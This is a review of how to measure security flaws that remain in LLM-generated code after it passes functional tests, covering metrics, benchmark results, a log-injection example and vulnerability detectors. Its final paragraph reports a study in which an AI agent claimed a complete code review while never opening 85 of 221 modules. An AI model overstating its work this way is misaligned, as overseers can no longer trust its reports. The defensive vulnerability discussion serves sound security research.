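# Measuring the risk that remains in generated code after it passes its tests

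## What passing tests leave unmeasured

A developer describes in ordinary language what a function should do, a large language model returns code, and the developer or an automated pipeline tests the code before keeping it. Those tests check whether the program does the job described. They give much less information about how it behaves under attack or on inputs that nobody thought to try, and none about whether the job itself hurts anyone. Software testers, security researchers and risk managers have each worked on parts of what these tests miss, and the vocabulary for measuring it comes from all three fields.

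### From prompt to accepted program

In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever decides if a program's output is right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) includes assertions, reference programs and human reviewers among the forms it may take. A functional oracle decides whether the program does what the description asked. The threshold for success is usually passing every test, but some scores are looser. Results for APPS, a set of coding-competition problems, also included the share of tests passed, because so few programs passed them all.

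The convention of judging language models' code by tests goes back to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model and the HumanEval benchmark. HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a program counts as correct if it passes the tests for its problem. Earlier work had compared the text of the generated code with a reference solution, which fails because very different programs can do the same job. Tests avoid this problem, and developers already use them to judge code.

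The score they used is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples from the model passes the functional oracle. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c samples that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k samples drawn at random from the n, without replacement, include no passing program. If 3 of 10 samples pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 0.83 and underestimates pass@5 on average.

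A high pass@k at large k means that at least one of the samples probably passes the tests, but the metric assumes that whoever chooses among them already has those tests. In the 2021 experiments, a version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the tests to choose from 100 samples. It solved 44.5% when they instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) therefore treat k = 1, the single completion that a developer typically accepts, as the everyday case.

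The word "correct" has caused some confusion about code that passes its tests. Santos de Moura and colleagues call such code "functionally plausible", and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* likewise uses "plausibility" for acceptance by one specified test suite, though a broader suite may reject the same patch. "Passing code" is a plainer term for code that met the threshold but may still be wrong.

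### Residual risk

Risk managers call the risk that remains after a precaution *residual risk*. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied", and a variant definition there refers to controls and countermeasures. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI risk framework (now under revision), defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences.

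For generated code, the control is the requirement that a program pass its functional tests. Residual risk is the probability and severity of everything that can still go wrong with a program that has passed them. An estimate needs both, and they are measured separately.

The functional threshold removes programs that don't work, including some that are secure, but it wasn't designed to stop attackers. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *CWEval*, a benchmark for secure code generation, that a model could avoid every vulnerability by returning a function that does nothing. The tests would reject that function. A security score over all the code a model produces can therefore be better than the score for the code people keep, so it is more useful to measure how much of the passing code is dangerous.

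### A log function that passes its tests

Take a Python function that records incoming messages in a log file:

```python
def log_message(path, timestamp, msg):
    with open(path, "a") as log:
        log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

Santos de Moura and colleagues found the formatted string in the last line when they inspected model-written code by hand. The function passes a reasonable test, which sends the message "Order 118 shipped" at 09:14 and checks that the file contains "[09:14] Received: Order 118 shipped".

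Now an attacker sends a message that contains a line break: the word "hello", then a new line that begins "[09:15] Received:" and continues "Refund approved by manager". The function writes the text exactly as it came, and the log reads:

```
[09:14] Received: hello
[09:15] Received: Refund approved by manager
```

Nobody sent the second message as a message of its own, and a person reading the file has no way to know that.

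This flaw is listed as *CWE-117* in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue of the types of flaw that can turn into vulnerabilities. The entry covers programs that put outside input into a log without neutralising its special characters. According to MITRE, an intruder can exploit this to cover their tracks or implicate somebody else, and a malformed log entry can break the software that processes the log, or even be used to attack it.

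One extra line of code fixes this by replacing each line break in the message with a visible code such as "\n" before writing it. *pyscg-0022*, a page in the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guide to Python, gives a stricter version. If the username contains only characters from a short permitted list, the code logs the failed login normally. Otherwise, it records the rejected name in escaped form on a single line.

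The repaired function and the original give identical output for "Order 118 shipped". Both pass with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds where they were:

$$P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{pass}) = P(\text{vulnerable})$$

A reviewer who thought before the test that the function was 80% likely to be forgeable should still think so afterwards. (The equation compares two working versions. It ignores broken programs, which the test does remove.)

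Each task in Peng and colleagues' benchmark comes with one reference program that passes only the functional tests and another that also passes the security tests. The pair shows that the functional tests don't distinguish between the two programs, and that a secure solution can still provide all the required functionality. Distinguishing between them requires a security oracle, which runs the program on an input crafted for the attack and checks what happens. Even then, a pass covers only the attacks that someone wrote tests for.

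### Why more of the same tests would not help much

Tests sample the intended uses of a program. Someone testing a messaging program, for example, imagines customers sending messages and picks a few typical ones, perhaps adding an empty message or a very long one. An attacker looks for a single input that exploits the program and sends it deliberately.

Tests drawn from ordinary traffic can miss an input that an attacker would send deliberately. Suppose one ordinary message in a million contains a line break followed by text that looks like a log entry. A thousand tests drawn at random from that traffic would have about a 0.1% chance of including such a message. An attacker trying to forge a log entry would send one with 100% probability, however many ordinary messages the tester had tried.

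Larger test suites catch mistakes that smaller ones miss. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded HumanEval to 80 times as many tests, and almost every model's pass@k fell, by as much as 28.9% at k = 100. But the added tests still checked only whether functions return the right answer. Most tasks in functional benchmarks involve no security-critical operation, as Peng and colleagues observe, so the code has few vulnerabilities for extra tests to find.

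Adding more tests also doesn't correct a wrong expected result. Suppose a tester adds a message with a line break and expects the text to appear in the file unchanged. The vulnerable function passes this test and the repaired one fails it. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, what a pass proves depends on the behaviour the suite covers, the validity of its expected outcomes and the environment in which it runs. Adding tests mainly improves coverage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers a better measure than the number of tests: the range of plausible wrong behaviour that an oracle can reject. By that measure, the log function's test is decent at catching a missing timestamp but cannot detect forged entries.

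### Security, reliability and harm

Forgery is a **security** risk, because an adversary picks the input. The same function has other problems that need no adversary.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes its definition of **reliability** from an international standard. Under that definition, a reliable item keeps doing what it is required to do, under stated conditions and over a stated period, and never fails. Code that saves customer messages to a file can pass its tests and still fail when a customer ends a message with an emoji. If the computer's default text encoding has no emoji, Python raises an error and the message is never saved. Emoji are ordinary in customer messages, but the tests either included none or ran on a machine with a different default encoding.

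Researchers see failures of this kind in larger programs. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) describes "partial fixes", in which a function needs the same repair in several places and the model makes it in only some of them. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tried to count such failures among patches for real software issues that had passed every test in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. An adversarial auditor tried to write new tests that the developers' own fix would pass and the model's patch would fail, and it overturned 26.8% of the patches this way. That figure may somewhat overstate the error rate, because a developer's fix can contain incidental choices that the issue never required, and a patch that differs on one of those isn't necessarily wrong. Still, the figure is far too high for such differences to explain all of it.

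**Harm** can occur even when the program has no defect. Suppose someone who wants to read a former partner's private messages asks for the log function and installs it on that person's phone, where it records every message correctly. The code passes a functional oracle and may pass a security oracle too. NIST quotes a definition of safety under which a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment. Testing the code against the request can't establish that it is safe in this sense, because here the danger comes from the request itself.

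One line of code can create more than one of these risks. If a customer pastes a postal address into a message, its line breaks will split the log entry, a reliability failure with the same cause and fix as the forgery. But a single failure rate can't represent reliability, forgery and harm, because their probabilities depend on different things. How often the address problem occurs depends on how customers write. Forgery depends on whether anyone has a motive and can reach the function, and harm depends on who asked for the program and what they do with it.

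### One program, one model, one body of code

Estimates also differ in what they describe. A single program either has a particular flaw, such as a log function that lets an attacker forge entries, or it doesn't. Any probability assigned to that flaw expresses the reviewer's uncertainty, which a closer inspection can resolve.

Researchers describe a model's output in general with rates such as pass@k. They estimate security rates the same way, by drawing many samples for many tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues took 100 samples for each of 119 tasks, or 11,900 programs per model. The resulting rate describes the model on those tasks under those prompts, but it doesn't show whether a particular function is secure.

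The third thing to score is a whole body of accepted code, such as everything a company has merged in a year. Suppose the company accepts 2,000 functions from a model, 40 of them write outside text to a log, and the model fails to handle line breaks in nine out of ten of those. About 36 functions would then let an attacker forge log entries, and the attacker needs only one of them. Those 36 are 90% of the logging functions and 1.8% of the accepted code, and both figures are correct.

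A benchmark's failure rate usually can't be applied directly to a company's codebase. Peng and colleagues required a security-relevant operation in every task. That is sensible for comparing models, but not all code contains such an operation, so multiplying the resulting rate by the size of a codebase would be misleading. A company's own rate also depends on what its developers ask for and which programs its reviewers reject. NIST similarly warns that AI risks measured in the laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation.

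### Three meanings of "later generation"

A flaw in code that passes its tests can last longer than the program that first contained it, and "the next generation" of that code may mean any of three things.

If an exploit forges a log entry, someone may show the model that entry and ask for a corrected function. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of secure code generation, classes this as post-generation feedback: the model receives a tool's warning, a crash or a successful exploit and revises the program without any change to its parameters. Patir and colleagues note that the model may not know the relevant security practice, or may know it but put the check in the wrong place. A bare "fail" doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it gives the model little help in revising the program.

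Code that passes its tests may also be used to train the next model, either as examples or through rewards for code that scores well. If passing the tests is the only requirement, a log function that allows forged entries goes into the training data as an example of good work, and the new model learns to write more code like it.

Code that passes its tests may also be used to produce more programs. Some self-improving agents keep a pool of candidate programs, score them, and modify the best ones to produce new candidates. The log function has a perfect test score, so it stays in the pool, and its descendants inherit the line that writes the message without altering it.

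## How often passing code is insecure

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how much of its passing code has a security flaw like the forgeable entries in the log function. The usual measures all come from two counts per task, but one measure can improve while another gets worse.

### Counting the programs that pass both oracles

Draw n programs from a model for task i and run both oracles on each. Let p_i be the number that pass the functional oracle and b_i the number that pass the functional and the security oracle. Putting each count into the pass@k formula and averaging over T tasks gives two scores:

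$$\text{func@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-p_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right] \qquad \text{func-sec@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-b_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

These are the names Peng and colleagues use in CWEval. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) has the same joint score under the name secure-pass@k. Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer* (2026), then introduced the functionality-security gap and the conditional vulnerability rate (CVR):

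$$\text{gap}(k) = \text{func@}k - \text{func-sec@}k \qquad \text{CVR} = \frac{p-b}{p}$$

Here p and b are totals over any group of tasks, such as all the tasks that probe for log injection.

Subtracting the two formulas for a single task makes the gap easier to interpret:

$$\text{gap}_i(k) = \frac{\binom{n-b_i}{k}-\binom{n-p_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The first term in the numerator counts the sets of k samples in which no program passes both oracles. The second counts the sets in which no program works. Their difference is the number of sets that contain working code, none of it secure.

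Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task, 8 of them pass the functional tests, and 5 of those 8 are also secure. Then func@1 is 0.80, func-sec@1 is 0.50 and the gap is 0.30. The CVR is 3/8, or 0.375, which is the chance that a developer who accepts one passing program gets an insecure one.

At k = 5, the gap falls to about 0.004, even though the programs are the same. Only two programs fail the functional tests, so any five samples include a working one and func@5 is 1. Of the 252 possible sets of five, only one misses all five secure programs, so func-sec@5 is 251/252. A developer who draws five samples and keeps a working one at random still has a 37.5% chance of keeping an insecure one. The small gap is relevant only to a developer who has a security oracle to pick out a secure program.

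If every task has the same number of samples, the gap at k = 1 equals func@1 multiplied by the CVR (here 0.80 × 0.375). So the gap can shrink because the code gets safer or because less of it works. For example, Peng and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7B before and after applying SafeCoder, a method that fine-tunes a model on secure and insecure examples. The model's func@1 fell from 31% to 15% and its func-sec@1 from 14% to 7%. The gap fell from 17 points to 8, but the CVR fell only from 55% to 52%.

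The CVR can also mislead, because pooling gives the most weight to tasks where many samples pass. If all 100 samples pass on an easy task and 10 are insecure, while only 10 of 100 pass on a hard task and 9 of those are insecure, the pooled CVR is 19/110, or 17%. A developer who needs both functions, and keeps asking until each one passes, faces a 10% chance of a flaw in the first and a 90% chance in the second, an average of 50%.

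### Security scores that reward broken code

Peng and colleagues warned about functions that do nothing, and Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) found one in practice. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, they asked DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for a function that creates files containing random numbers. The program worked, but outside input could make it write to directories it should never touch. When they added CodeGuard+, which steers the model's choice of words towards secure code, the model returned only the import statements and the function's opening line. No attack on that program can succeed, so it gets a perfect score when only security is measured.

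Dai and colleagues tested four such methods on seven models. On BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 Python tasks, the methods broke an average of 42% of the programs that had been working and secure. The researchers also manually inspected DeepSeek-Coder programs that had gone from working but insecure to secure but broken. PromSec, which keeps revising the prompt until a scanner finds nothing, had simply removed the vulnerable code in 92% of its cases.

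Func-sec@k gives these programs no credit, but it gives none to a nearly finished program either. Dai and colleagues considered that too strict, since a developer can often add a few missing lines. Their SAFE measure gives partial credit:

$$\text{SAFE@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{secure}_i \cdot \frac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1}$$

For the i-th program, secure_i is 1 if the detectors find no vulnerability and 0 otherwise, and c_i is the share of functional tests it passes. A program with any detected vulnerability scores 0, even if it passes every test. A secure program scores 1 if it passes every test, 0.71 if it passes 80%, and 0.38 if it passes half. An empty function that passes none scores 0. Because of the exponential, each additional test passed adds more to the score than the one before.

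SAFE is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it can't be read as a probability. A score of 0.38 could come from a model that writes complete, secure programs 38% of the time and unusable ones otherwise, or from a model whose programs are all secure but half finished, so none could be accepted. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) keep the strict joint score as their main result for this sort of reason and report SAFE beside it in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*.

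In PromSec's results with GPT-3.5-Turbo on BigCodeBench, some measures improved while others got worse. One scanner's security score rose from 64% to 73%, but func-sec@1 fell from 32% to 24% and SAFE@1 from 0.44 to 0.38. The CVR calculated from the same results fell from 37% to 23%, because func@1 had dropped from 51% to 32%. Much less of the code worked, but a smaller share of the working code was vulnerable. Func@1 and func-sec@1 are the two numbers to ask for, because a reader can work out both the gap and the CVR from them.

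### Three generations of models on the same tasks

The largest set of such numbers comes from Santos de Moura and colleagues, who tested 32 models on CWEval. The models belong to seven families. One is Google's, one is OpenAI's, and the other five (Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax) are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The study includes three successive flagships from each family, plus cheaper compact models where available. Each model wrote 11,900 programs, for a total of 380,800.

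The 119 tasks cover 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task is to write one function, and the prompt never mentions security. A program fails the security oracle only if it behaves insecurely under attack, whatever its source code looks like.

In every family, the newest flagship writes more code that is both working and secure than the first one did, but no family has closed the gap. Among the newest flagships, the gap at k = 1 ranges from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between its first and newest versions, OpenAI narrowed its gap the most, by 17.5 points. DeepSeek narrowed its gap by 9.4 points, and the other four open-weight families narrowed theirs by 3.7 to 5.6. Google's gap changed by 2.7 points, which is small enough to be chance.

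The gap between func@1 and func-sec@1 understates how much Google's models improved. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, func@1 rose from 0.69 to 0.94 and func-sec@1 rose by about as much, so the gap barely changed. But more programs now pass, so the insecure ones are a smaller share of them. That share, the CVR, is the gap divided by func@1, and it fell from about 45% to 30%. On tasks like these, a developer who accepts one passing program from the newer model is about a third less likely to get an insecure one.

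Cannavale and colleagues studied GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama and concluded that models get smarter but not safer, with only the two proprietary families narrowing the gap. In the wider study, all five open-weight families also narrowed their gaps significantly, which contradicts the split between proprietary and open-weight models. Llama was the only open-weight family in the earlier study. The two studies have similar results for GPT, whose gap fell from 0.36 to 0.14 in one and from 0.30 to 0.13 in the other.

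Upgrading doesn't always help. The middle versions of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot had wider gaps at k = 50 than their predecessors, which suggests that on some tasks they no longer produced any secure solution in 50 attempts. Choosing a cheaper model can also be riskier. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared compact models with their flagships in 22 cases and found nine significant differences, eight of which favoured the flagship. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap at k = 1 than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

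Log injection (CWE-117) has a CVR near the maximum in every family, tier and version. So does HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), in which a program copies line breaks from outside input into a web response header, letting an attacker add their own content. OpenAI's models are a partial exception on CWE-113. GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs, but the next version lost some of that gain. Cannavale and colleagues found the same two persistent weaknesses in the model families they studied. A repair as short as the one for the log function fixes either weakness, so a lack of coding ability is a poor explanation for them.

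**Weaknesses that come back.** One task asks for a function that searches a text for a pattern. Earlier models used a plain text search. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treat the pattern as a regular expression, a search language in which certain patterns take extremely long to run on certain texts. The caller supplies both the pattern and the text, so an attacker can use up the machine's processing time (CWE-400). This solution is more general and passes the functional tests just as well.

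Other regressions are harder to explain, and an improving average can hide all of them. Code from OpenAI's newest models sometimes reads beyond the end of a block of memory (CWE-125) on tasks where GPT-4o's code never did. Gemini went from almost no integer overflows (CWE-190) to the highest rate among the newest models with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna, a compact model, writes less secure code than GPT-5 mini in most of the 16 worst categories.

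**Differences between languages.** C has the highest CVR in 27 of the 32 models, but the differences between languages are largest within individual weaknesses. For example, when a program has to check a cryptographic signature (CWE-347), the CVR is 0.73 in Go, 0.71 in C and 0.04 in Python. The insecure programs check the signature but accept any algorithm from the relevant group. Python's library requires the programmer to name a specific algorithm, so nearly every Python program does.

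On another task, loading data from a YAML file (CWE-502), the CVR is 0.80 in Python and 0.00 in JavaScript. The Python prompt imports an unsafe loader, which most programs use, while the JavaScript loader is safe by default. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models follow the shortest path that the language or the prompt offers. Developers may therefore reduce the risk more by supplying a safe function in the prompt than by switching models.

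These rates are less precise than the total of 380,800 programs suggests. All the programs answer the same 119 tasks, and several CWEs are covered by only one or two tasks. The gap on any one task lies between 0 and 1, so when the average gap is 0.28, the standard deviation across tasks is at most √(0.28 × 0.72), or 0.45. If the tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, the standard error would be up to 0.45/√119, about 0.04, and a 95% interval could extend 8 points either way. Many of the tasks are translations of one another into different languages, which could make the real margin wider, and drawing more samples per task wouldn't narrow it.

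### Why other benchmarks give different rates

Each CWEval task is to write a single function with a given signature, and the tests usually check for one weakness. The share of passing code that is insecure is often much higher when the task is larger or more attacks are tested.

In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave models 307 tasks as plain descriptions, without a signature or starter code. Each task has a suite of functional tests and a suite of security tests, and a program passes a suite only if it passes every test in it. In all three languages, GPT-5 did best among the ten models they called directly. In Python, 38.6% of its programs passed the functional suite and 14.8% passed both, so 62% of the working programs were insecure.

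The length of the security suites explains much of this. GPT-5's Python programs passed 73% of the individual security tests, but only 34.5% of the programs passed every security test for their task. If a program meets each requirement with probability 0.73, independently of the others, it meets three of them with probability 0.39 and five with probability 0.21. Real requirements aren't independent, but a program is still less likely to meet all of them when there are more. Among the failures that Patir and colleagues audited, nine of the ten programs that mishandled hostile input contained a check that missed the attack.

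The functional rate is low mainly because the descriptions didn't specify the form of the output. Of 15 functional failures in the audit, 14 came from output in the wrong form, such as an answer with an unwanted wrapper around it.

On these tasks, passing functional tests was little evidence that a program was secure. Of all GPT-5's Python programs, 34.5% were secure, compared with 38% of those that passed. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figures were 51% and 52%.

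A coding agent runs a model in a loop in which it can edit files, execute commands and revise its work. The results depend on the agent. Codex and OpenHands both ran GPT-5.4, but 24.3% of Codex's Python programs passed both suites, compared with 9.5% of OpenHands's. More than half of OpenHands's actions were chores such as listing directories and looking for project instructions in an empty workspace. Patir and colleagues rightly limit this finding to tasks that provide no existing codebase or tests, since agents normally have both to work with.

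*BaxBench* (2025) tests complete backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server, rather than individual functions. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. The paper reports that its exploits succeed against around half of the applications that pass the functional tests. An attacker can try several parts of a backend and needs only one attack to succeed.

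SusVibes, the benchmark in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), gives agents 186 requests for new features in existing repositories, covering 79 CWEs. "Vibe coding" means describing software in ordinary language and accepting the result with little review. The agent has to work out the security requirements itself. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* cites results from an earlier version with 200 tasks. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 61% of them, but only about 10% of its solutions were both working and secure, which implies a CVR above 80%. The tasks come from repositories where developers had already had to fix a real security incident, so human developers made security mistakes there too.

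| Source | Task | System | Working code | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | One function, signature supplied | Gemini 3.1 Pro, single call | 94% | 30% |
| Patir and colleagues | Program from a description, Python | GPT-5, single call | 39% | 62% |
| Patir and colleagues | The same | Codex with GPT-5.4, agent | 47% | 48% |
| *BaxBench* | Complete backend | 11 models from early 2025 | varies | around half |
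| Endor Labs | Feature in an existing repository | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | over 80% |

The table can't be used to rank the systems, because the task, the model and the security tests all differ between rows. It does show that a CVR is specific to a combination of model, workflow and type of task.

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) found far lower rates in ordinary maintenance work. They examined patches for issues in SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Llama 3.3 introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities across 131 of 21,294 issues (0.6%). The developers' patches for the same issues introduced 12. On the smaller test set of 2,294 issues, GPT-5.4 nano introduced three vulnerabilities and the developers introduced two.

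Much of the difference arises because most bug reports have nothing to do with security. The counting method was also strict. A patch became a candidate only if at least two of three static analysers found new problems in the same file, and one of the researchers then checked each finding by hand. Sajadi and colleagues say their count is incomplete. They also included patches that fail the functional tests, so 0.6% isn't a CVR.

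Averages over patches can hide a few patches with many vulnerabilities. OpenHands introduced 44 confirmed vulnerabilities on the test set, and 35 of them came from three issues. For one of those issues, it produced a patch of more than 500,000 lines.

### How much a security prompt helps

All the CWEval results from Santos de Moura and colleagues come from prompts that don't mention security. Peng and colleagues tested four older models with an added instruction to write secure code without vulnerabilities. Func-sec@1 rose by between 1 and 4 points for three of the models and fell by almost 3 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

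A July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, tested newer models and stronger interventions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the study. Kabanov ran two Google models (Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks from SusVibes and from CyberSecEval, a benchmark of shorter snippets. The models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation.

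The two public accounts differ on what the security figure of 24% to 36% measures. Lagonsin describes it as the share of all answers that were both working and secure. The sponsor's summary, Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, describes it as the share of working code that was secure. Lagonsin also reports that two-thirds to three-quarters of the working outputs contained the flaw, which fits the sponsor's version better. On either reading, more than half of the working code was insecure.

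Telling the models to follow security best practice raised the share of repository tasks' code that was both working and secure by only 1 to 8 points, much like the sentence Peng and colleagues had added. Asking the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Requiring them to write a threat model first, a list of who might attack the program and how, brought the share of working and secure code to 43–49%. Adding a separate security review afterwards brought it to 47–56%.

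In several cases that Kabanov audited, the model's notes included the exact defence the task needed, but its code omitted it. This is some evidence that the models had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it. The incomplete checks in *DUALGAUGE* are consistent with this.

The threat model and the review together used four to five times as much computing as generation alone. Whether they are worthwhile depends on what else could be done with the same computing, such as generating several more samples and running a security test to choose between them. Checkmarx, which paid for the study, sells application security tools, so it gains from a finding that generated code needs checking. Checkmarx says that The Weather Report kept full control of the design and conclusions. The results are in line with those of the academic benchmarks, which makes the funding less worrying.

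### A vendor's scan of all generated code

The most widely quoted figures come from another security company, Veracode, which has models complete 80 coding tasks and then runs its own static analyser on the results. The tasks cover four languages and four weaknesses, including log injection. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that 55% of tasks end in secure code. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) reported an average of 56% in July, almost unchanged from 55% at the start of the series.

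Scores vary widely between models. According to *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, Veracode's summary of its 2026 report, GPT-5.5 scored 68%, while six of the 11 models tested that summer scored between 50% and 53%. The average can therefore change when Veracode adds or drops models, even if no model improves.

Veracode doesn't limit the figure to code that passes functional tests. Its reports give a rate of correct syntax, now above 95%, but a program with correct syntax can still do the wrong thing. Suppose that out of 100 programs, 80 work and a scanner flags 44. If all 20 broken programs are flagged, then 24 of the 80 working programs are too, a CVR of 30%. If no broken programs are flagged, the CVR is 44/80, or 55%. The published average isn't enough to determine where in that range the CVR falls, and scanner errors add further uncertainty. The series is useful for tracking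 results on one vendor's fixed test over time, but much less useful for estimating the risk in code that somebody has tested and kept.

### Choosing a starting probability for a new program

When a reviewer has a passing program but no security evidence about it yet, the best starting estimate is the CVR for the same model, weakness type and language, measured on similar tasks with a similar prompt. For a function that writes outside text to a log, about 0.9 is reasonable for any current model, because the CVR for CWE-117 is near the maximum almost everywhere. For a function that checks a signed token, the pooled rates suggest about 0.7 in Go and 0.04 in Python. The Python figure depends on a library that forces the safe choice, so it shouldn't carry over to a program that uses a different library.

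If there is no rate for the specific weakness, the reviewer can use the model's overall CVR as a rough starting estimate, provided the program performs some security-relevant operation. That rate is about 0.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5.6 Sol it is at least 0.13, since func@1 can't be more than 1 and the CVR can't be lower than the gap. A reviewer who isn't sure that the program performs such an operation should multiply the rate by the probability that it does.

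Programs with several risky operations need a higher figure. If operation j has a flaw with probability r_j and the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-\prod_j (1-r_j)$$

For a Go function that checks a token (0.73) and writes a log entry (0.9), the starting estimate for the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.97. The true chance is lower if the flaws tend to occur together, but never below the higher of the two rates, 0.9.

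Several published numbers can't serve as a starting probability that passing code is insecure. The gap at k = 50 describes what an ideal selector could find among 50 attempts, and SAFE mixes security with partial success. Veracode's rate includes code that doesn't work. Func-sec@1 counts harmless broken programs as failures, so subtracting it from 1 on its own overstates the risk in code that passed.

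Even a well-matched CVR stops applying when the process that produced the code changes. A model upgrade can bring back an old weakness, and including a threat model or a safe function in the prompt can lower the rate. A developer who regenerates code until it passes the tests will accept more code for hard tasks, which contribute little data to the pooled CVR. In each case the remedy is to measure again on a few dozen different tasks, from the developer's own work if possible, because many samples of one task reveal little about other tasks.

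A benchmark CVR would be far too high an estimate of the risk in a routine bug fix to a mature project. The SWE-bench results suggest starting at a fraction of a percent for an ordinary patch and treating that as a lower estimate, because the strict counting may have missed many vulnerabilities. The estimate should be much higher if the patch runs a system command, evaluates text as code or loads untrusted data, because these operations accounted for most of the vulnerabilities that Sajadi and colleagues confirmed in Llama 3.3's patches.

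## How to detect a weakness and correct for the detector's errors

A reviewer who starts from a CVR of 0.40 can scan the program for more evidence, but the value of that evidence depends on how often the scanner is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of vulnerable programs that the scanner flags, and specificity is the share of clean programs that it leaves unflagged. A scanner that never flags anything has perfect specificity but zero sensitivity. Many papers report recall, which is another name for sensitivity, and precision, which is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable. Precision depends on how common the flaw is, so precision measured on one body of code may not hold for another.

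### Four kinds of detector

A **static analyser** reads source code without running it. Simple tools look for known dangerous patterns, and more elaborate ones trace outside input to the place where it can do damage. In the log function, a tracing tool would follow `msg` from the function's argument to `log.write`. A rule that covers only Python's standard logging library would miss the flaw, because the function writes to an ordinary file. A cruder rule might flag the repaired function as well as the original.

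Static analysis can cover a whole repository without anyone writing a test, and some tools can analyze code that doesn't run yet. But its recall varies widely. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a recall of 79% for the detector in CyberSecEval, measured against human labels. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) reports an average recall of 28% for CodeQL, GitHub's analysis engine, with a precision of 63%.

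The most relevant results are for code that already works. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compared analysers' flags with successful exploits on BaxBench. Semgrep, a pattern-matching analyser, flagged only 32.4% of the exploitable applications that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote. Across the study's benchmarks, flags identified insecure code barely better than chance.

An **exploit test** for the log function sends a message containing a line break and counts the entries in the file. A failure is hard to dispute because it comes with a working attack, so a well-written exploit test has a specificity close to 1. The input can also serve as feedback for a later model.

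The exploit test's sensitivity can be much lower. Suppose a developer fixes the log function by escaping "\n" but forgets the carriage return, which some log viewers also display as a new line. The function passes the test, but an attacker can still forge log entries.

*SecProbe* (2026) looked for such incomplete repairs in a benchmark of 353 tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna scored each patch twice against a reference repair, and a security expert reviewed the patches whose two scores differed by more than 20 points. The expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. The true number may be higher, since the expert did not review patches whose scores were closer together.

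Exploit tests take little effort to rerun but a lot to write, because somebody has to devise an attack for each weakness and build a safe environment to run it in. Benchmark developers can spread that work over thousands of programs, but a team with one unusual program has to do it all for that program.

**A model as judge.** A language model can judge a program without a rule or an exploit. It can also use context that a pattern matcher ignores, such as a comment saying that the messages come from strangers. This takes computing time rather than staff time, although people may have to sort through the false alarms. DeepSeek V3 had the highest false-positive ratio of the tools compared in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, and CodeQL and SonarQube had the lowest.

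A model may also review less code than its report implies. In one case from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an agent reviewed a codebase of 221 modules in which researchers had planted four defects. The agent correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 modules, but it never opened 85 of them, and it missed two of the defects. Planting defects is a good way to estimate a reviewer's sensitivity, but four are too few for a useful estimate, and planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones.

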